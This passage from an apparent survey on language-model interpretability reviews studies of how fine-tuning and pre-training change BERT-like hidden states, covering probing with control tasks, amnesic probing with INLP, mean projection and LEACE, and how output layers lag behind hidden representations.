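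Most of these studies compare models only before and after fine-tuning, though Zhou and Srikumar also followed the label clusters during fine-tuning. In *From Performance to Process* (2025), Hæstrup and Kristensen-McLachlan recorded the output at every step of fine-tuning. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, multilingual BERT and DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, on MNLI, MRPC and SST-2. They ran each combination of model and task once with fixed settings and once with settings optimised for the task, for 24 runs in total.

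They tracked the probabilities that the model assigned to the labels, not the hidden states of the layers below. For each training example j, they compared these probabilities p(j) with those for the 160 examples before it and the 160 after it:

novelty(j) = average of JSD(p(j), p(j − d)) for d = 1 to 160

resonance(j) = novelty(j) − average of JSD(p(j), p(j + d)) for d = 1 to 160

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. A prediction has high novelty if it differs from the preceding ones, and high resonance if later predictions resemble it more than earlier ones did.

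With fixed settings, novelty peaked about 10% of the way through training, then fell and fluctuated in a pattern that differed between tasks but was similar across models. With optimised settings, the novelty curves were much more irregular. Hæstrup and Kristensen-McLachlan found no clear turning points that matched changes in the learning curves, so fine-tuning showed no abrupt phase like the one BERT can go through in pre-training.

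These curves are hard to interpret as changes in the model because they compare predictions for different sentences. A perfect sentiment classifier that has stopped learning would give neighbouring positive and negative reviews completely different probabilities. With equal numbers of both, its novelty would be about 0.5 bits, while a model that always answers 50–50 would score 0. The early peak may therefore partly reflect the models starting to tell the labels apart. If the runs with fixed settings also saw the examples in the same order, that shared order could explain why different models produced similar curves on the same task. Running one fixed set of sentences through the model after each step would avoid both problems and would also work for hidden states.

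### A replication on molecules

Karnysheva, Klakow and Lee (2026), in *Probing Chemical Language Models*, repeated the comparison of pre-training and fine-tuning on eight newer encoders. These were trained with MLM on molecules written as strings of characters, so in place of linguistic properties, the researchers probed for chemical ones, such as whether a molecule contains a particular ring or acid group. They trained a linear probe on the CLS vector at every layer, then fine-tuned the models to predict how readily a molecule dissolves in fat or in water.

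Fine-tuning changed the probe scores less than pre-training had, and mostly in the upper layers. Scores changed more for groups of atoms known to affect solubility in fat than for other groups. Scores for carboxylic acids, which strongly reduce this solubility, rose in nearly all models. When models started with random weights, fine-tuning mostly lowered the scores in the upper layers, so pre-training seems to both add this information and make it more robust.

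The results fit the pattern in BERT, where fine-tuning mainly strengthens the distinctions that the new task needs. But the probes use only CLS, so Mosbach and colleagues' warning applies here too. Some of the gains may come from fine-tuning moving information into CLS that was already in the other tokens. Probing the average of all tokens would show how much of the chemical knowledge is new.

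## When does a change in hidden states show something the model uses?

A model uses a change in its hidden states only if reversing or removing that change would alter what the model does. Experiments that remove information from BERT's final hidden states show that its word predictions depend on part of speech and grammatical relations but little on where phrases begin and end, although probes can detect all three.

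Studies of hidden states can make three different claims: that the states changed, that they encode a property of the text, and that the model relies on that property. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, and the output layer uses only the first to choose between "is" and "are". If training adds 5 to the second number of every token, all the states change but contain no new information about the text. If training instead sets the second number to 1 for nouns and 0 for all other words, a probe can pick out the nouns perfectly. The model still doesn't rely on this information, because setting the second number to 0 everywhere would leave its predictions unchanged.

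The model could also start using the noun information without any change in the hidden states, if the output layer began to give the second number some weight.

### Control tasks

A probe can score well by recognising each word and memorising its usual label. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech label and kept it for all occurrences of the word. "Dog" might always count as a preposition, for example. Since the labels are random, a probe can learn them only by memorising them word by word. The measure of a good probe is its selectivity:

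selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows the results for the first contextual layer of ELMo.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but is far better at memorising. Its errors suggest that it also constructs categories itself. It often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, perhaps by combining separate signs of a plural and a name. The linear probe made this mistake less often.

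The control task for finding each word's grammatical parent replaced the real parent with the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. This choice was made at random for each distinct word and kept for all its occurrences. A nonlinear probe scored 93.0% on this task and 92.3% on the real one, so its high accuracy on the real task is poor evidence that the hidden states encode sentence structure.

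Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its control accuracy was also higher on the first (71.2% against 65.2%), so the second layer had higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy comes from word identity, which is easier to read there. In Voita and Titov's experiments, codelength favoured the first layer. The two results are compatible, because codelength is shorter when the labels are easier to learn, even if the probe learns them from word identity.

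A probe can often predict a word's part of speech from the word's identity alone. How easily it can recover that identity from BERT's hidden states changes across layers and during training, so its part-of-speech score can rise or fall even when the states encode the same information about grammar.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks make language unrealistically simple by removing ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it has only one label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially when the hidden states come from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe's capacity to memorise. Control tasks are still a common baseline, and the survey *Understanding AI from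 the Inside* (2026) presents them as one. But even a highly selective probe shows only that the hidden states contain a property, not that the model uses it.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT relies on a property by removing it from the final hidden states and passing the altered states to BERT's word-prediction layer. If the property matters for the prediction, accuracy should fall.

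Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts by training a linear classifier to predict the property. It then deletes the part of each hidden state that the classifier uses. For a single direction w of length 1, this is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

A second classifier may still predict the property from what remains, so the method repeats both steps until a new classifier is no more accurate than always choosing the most common label. As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions.

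They tested BERT-base on visible words, which it can largely copy, and on masked words. Before any removal, it correctly predicted about 94% of the visible words and 57–58% of the masked ones. The table shows its accuracy after removal, along with that of an ordinary linear probe on visible words.

| Property | Probe | Visible words, property removed | Visible words, random removal | Masked words, property removed | Masked words, random removal |
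|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The clearest contrast is between named entities and phrase boundaries. Always choosing the most common label would score 86% for named entities and 59% for phrase starts. The probe beats these baselines by only 7 points for named entities, compared with 26 for phrase starts. Yet removing named-entity information from the hidden states lowers BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words by about 11 points, while removing phrase-start information doesn't lower it.

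Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage to word prediction. This shows that a high probe score doesn't necessarily mean the model uses the property, though six properties are too few to establish a general rule.

The experiment tests only what information the prediction layer uses from the last hidden state. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them by the last layer.

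### How much else does the removal destroy?

INLP can delete most of a hidden state along with the property it targets. To remove dependency relations from visible words, it took out 738 directions from states with only 768 dimensions. For masked words, the count reached 820, so nothing was left. The random control also removed everything, which is why INLP and the control both score 4.7%. That row of the table therefore can't show whether BERT relies on dependency relations to predict masked words.

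A second control gave the correct label back to the model as 32 extra numbers and retrained the prediction step. Accuracy should have recovered if INLP had removed only the property. It recovered for part of speech but reached only 73.8% for dependency relations in visible words, so in that case INLP had also removed other information.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per label:

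w(label) = mean state of words with the label − mean state of all other words

LEACE also needs few directions, and it provably removes all the label information that a linear classifier could use. The table shows BERT's accuracy on visible words, which was 94.1% before removal.

| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
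| Part of speech, 45 labels | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

With INLP, the random control did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP can't establish a causal link there. But the control deleted 779 random directions in one case and 765 in the other, which leaves nothing or almost nothing of a 768-dimensional state, so it would have done severe damage whether or not BERT used the property.

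With the newer methods, random controls never lowered accuracy below 93.7%, whereas removing the property lowered accuracy in all three cases. BERT's prediction layer therefore relies on these properties, but removing dependency relations lowers accuracy by about 7 to 15 points, not 85. When the model received the correct labels again, accuracy returned to almost 97%.

The loss of accuracy also varied by type of word. Removing the 12-label version lowered accuracy on determiners by 68 points with either new method but did not change it on verbs.

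All three methods remove only what a linear classifier can find, but BERT's prediction layer has a nonlinear step that might use information stored in another form. Any method that removes part of speech also removes whatever varies with it, such as some information about word frequency. Even a precise removal therefore shows only that the model relies on something within this related information, and finding out which part matters requires comparing part of speech with other properties.

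### Large changes away from the important components

Amnesic probing examines a finished model. Li and colleagues (2026) instead studied fine-tuning, comparing the parts of a model that change most with the parts that matter for the new task. They tested GPT-2, Qwen2 and two Llama models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation.

They measured change by comparing attention patterns and hidden states before and after fine-tuning. To measure importance, they corrupted the input, for example by masking "tedious" in "a sometimes tedious film", and estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the answer:

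importance = |average of gradient · (normal activation − corrupted activation)|

The gradient measures how sensitive the answer is to a change in the receiving component. The product is only an approximation, so they also tested the 400 highest-scoring connections directly. Keeping only these connections preserved at least 90% of performance. Replacing their normal signals with those from the corrupted input lowered performance by 79–86%, while doing the same to 400 random connections lowered it by 44–67%.

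Hidden states changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, while the important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often different ones. The layers where attention changed most weren't necessarily important either. Li and colleagues call the relationship between change and importance weak, based on comparing the layer profiles rather than on a correlation coefficient.

The changes may still have been useful. Importance measures what the fine-tuned model relies on, including components that already worked well before fine-tuning and didn't need to change. A small change in an important middle layer can also grow as it passes through the layers above. The result shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to which parts of the model the task depends on. This agrees with the freezing tests on BERT.

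Li and colleagues also froze components that two tasks shared, then fine-tuned the rest of the model on one of the tasks. Performance on the other task was 2–84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they tried. They didn't freeze an equal number of other components for comparison, so part of the benefit may come from changing less of the model.

### Preserving the states or the predictions

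Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured how much of a layer's activity a model needs to keep its predictions. They studied eight checkpoints each of seven models, including three encoders: two sizes of EuroBERT and ModernCamemBERT. At six depths, they split the output of the feed-forward step into several hundred components, or about a thousand in the largest model. They then rebuilt it with a weight on each component:

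rebuilt output = b + Σᵢ zᵢ uᵢ vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the direction of component i, uᵢ is its strength for the current token, b is a constant, and zᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1. Training penalized the sum of the weights, so it kept a component only if that component lowered the rest of the loss by more than it added to the penalty.

One set of weights had to reproduce the original output of the feed-forward step as closely as possible, and another had to preserve the model's predicted probabilities. The last two columns of the table refer to the second set. The error is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for replacing every token's vector with the average vector. All values are medians over layers, checkpoints and four ways of forming the components.

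| Model | Kept to preserve the output vectors | Kept to preserve predictions | Loss of accuracy, points | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroBERT, 210 million | 73.1% | 6.6% | 0.33 | 0.86 |
| EuroBERT, 610 million | 57.5% | 2.7% | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| ModernCamemBERT | 73.0% | 0.8% | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Pythia, 70 million | 84.2% | 46.6% | 2.10 | 0.53 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 75.2% | 22.9% | 1.63 | 0.81 |
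| Pythia, 410 million | 64.9% | 10.1% | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| OLMo, 1 billion | 20.8% | 0.6% | 1.20 | 1.00 |

In the median model, preserving the vectors took 73% of the components, while preserving the predictions took only 6.6%. Vectors reconstructed from that 6.6% were hardly closer to the originals than the average vector was, but accuracy fell by less than a point.

The gap arises because the rest of the network is more sensitive to some directions than to others. For a small change Δ, the effect on the predictions is approximately

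½ Δᵀ G Δ

where G describes this sensitivity. Reconstruction error treats all directions alike. Suppose the vectors have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and the predictions are 1,000 times as sensitive to the second. Dropping the first direction loses 99% of the variance but does only a tenth as much damage to the predictions as dropping the second.

A similarity measure that gives more weight to high-variance directions, such as CKA, could therefore show a drastic change in these vectors when the predictions barely differ. It could also fail to detect a small change that has a large effect on the predictions. Davari and colleagues had shown a related problem by lowering CKA without harming a classifier, but they designed the changes to do this.

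The 6.6% applies to a single feed-forward step, not to a whole hidden state. Bernas and colleagues altered one feed-forward step at a time, while the residual connection carried the rest of the hidden state past it. In 31% of the ModernCamemBERT cases, no component had a weight above one half, so the feed-forward step was almost dispensable for the predictions tested in those cases. Part of the gap therefore comes from how little a single step contributes.

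The percentages also depend on the penalty, which was the same for both goals although their losses have different scales. The weights chosen to preserve predictions changed the predicted probabilities about twice as much as the weights chosen to preserve the vectors. The comparison shows that the two goals favour different components, but not the minimum number each requires.

Components did not all become sufficient at the same stage of training. The effect of the selected weights on predictions grew over training in ModernCamemBERT and shrank in the smaller EuroBERT. Each model comes from a single training run, so these differences can't be attributed to architecture or data.

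### When the output layer lags behind

Predictions can also give a misleading picture of early hidden states. The output layer compares the final hidden state h with a vector w for each token in the vocabulary, and training changes both. Between two checkpoints, a token's score changes by

Δscore = Δh · w + h · Δw + Δh · Δw

A model may therefore start to give correct answers because its hidden states improved, because its output layer improved, or both.

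*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes in left-to-right models. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia with a billion weights scores "is" above "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". The output layer from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, scores "are" higher. In the version with 6.9 billion weights, a linear probe could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly by step 512, while the model's verb predictions were still at chance.

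The finished model's output layer can misread an early checkpoint's hidden states because it is fitted to the finished model's coordinates. Suppose an early checkpoint represents plural subjects as (1, 0) and singular ones as (−1, 0). If the final output layer subtracts the first number from the second and chooses "are" when the result is positive, it gets every case wrong, although a new probe trained on the same states would separate the two groups perfectly.

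In a test by He and colleagues on a set of agreement sentences, the final output layer raised the accuracy of the step-1,000 hidden states from 80.0% to 92.5%. When they rotated that layer to match the early output layer as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%, so the gain depended on how the early and final coordinates happened to line up. In next-token prediction on ordinary text, an output layer from an intermediate checkpoint worked best on early states in all nine languages tested, even after alignment.

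In small models that differed only in the learning rate of the output layer, a higher rate made the predictions catch up sooner with what probes could read from the hidden states. Cutting the rate to a quarter of its usual value delayed this catch-up from step 1,024 to step 2,048. The final losses were nearly equal, so the point in training when an ability appears in a model's predictions can shift without much effect on the finished model.

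BERT may behave differently because it uses the same table of token vectors for input and output and applies an extra transformation before scoring tokens. But BLiMP accuracy depends on BERT's output layer as well as its hidden states, while a probe bypasses the output layer. If the output layer lags behind the hidden states, that could be another reason why probes detect grammar earlier in pre-training than BLiMP does.

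### Checking a claim about use

For example, a study might claim that BERT begins to use part of speech within the first 10,000 steps of pre-training. To show that the hidden states changed, the distance between checkpoints must be clearly larger than the distance between models trained from different seeds, which was considerable in Touchent and de la Clergerie's French encoders.

To show that hidden states contain part-of-speech information, researchers need to train a new probe at each checkpoint and include a control task and a baseline at step 0. In one of He and colleagues' tests, for example, the input says that Jane waited while Lisa gave away a ring, and the model has to name Jane as the recipient. A probe identified the recipient 92.8% of the time even before the model had learned anything.

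To test whether BERT uses part of speech, one can remove that information from the hidden states at each checkpoint and measure the loss on masked words, with the same two controls as in amnesic probing. The checkpoint's own output layer should make the predictions, and a separate probe should check for information that the output layer can't yet use.

Such a test would show when during training BERT uses the property, but not whether BERT needed it to learn something else. Testing that requires changing the training itself, as with the penalty that suppressed attention between grammatical neighbours.

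Müller-Eberstein and colleagues showed that probes can read part of speech from the hidden states by step 10,000 of pre-training. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from a finished BERT and showed that the model relies on it. When this reliance begins is still unknown. Repeating the removal on early MultiBERT-type checkpoints, with mean projection or LEACE, would help to establish this.
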